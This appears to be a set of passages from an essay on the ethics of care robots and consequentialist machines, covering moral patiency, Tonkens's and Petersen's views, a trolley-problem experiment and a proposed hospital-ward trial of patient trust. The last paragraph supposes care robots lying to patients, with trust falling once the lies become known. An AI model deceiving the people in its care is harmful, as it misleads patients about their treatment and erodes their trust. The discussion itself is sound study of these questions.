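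If a consequentialist machine gave its successor fixed rules and then shut down, the successor would lack the reasons for those rules and have no basis for deciding when to revise them if circumstances changed. Parfit had a similar worry about a society in which everyone had forgotten consequentialism. Designers could reduce the risk by recording the reasons for the rules and making sure people can still change them.

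### Evidence that would help settle the question

Tonkens's objections depend on whether the machines are moral patients. Finding out whether they are conscious might not settle this, since *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) points to theories on which having desires or being an agent could be enough for moral status. Even if none of these theories is probable, it is hard to rule them all out. Researchers would therefore need a defensible account of which properties give a being moral status, and evidence about which machines have them.

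Even someone who agreed that a care robot was a person could disagree with Tonkens about whether its makers had wronged it. Petersen, who defends AI servants, maintains that people could create artificial persons with real ethical significance, but denies that menial work would simply make them slaves.

The consequentialist argument depends on how people respond to machines when they know how those machines make decisions. In an online experiment based on the trolley problem, Scheutz and Malle compared people's judgements of a robot and a human who had to decide whether to kill some people to save others. Such experiments can show whether people hold robots and humans to different standards, but patients may approve of a robot's choice in a story and still withhold information from a similar robot in a hospital.

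A better test would compare wards that use different robots and tell patients truthfully how each one decides. Researchers could measure how much patients disclose, how often they check what the robot tells them, and how well they recover. The trial would have to last long enough for patients to hear about a robot's lies, because trust might fall only after the first few became public.
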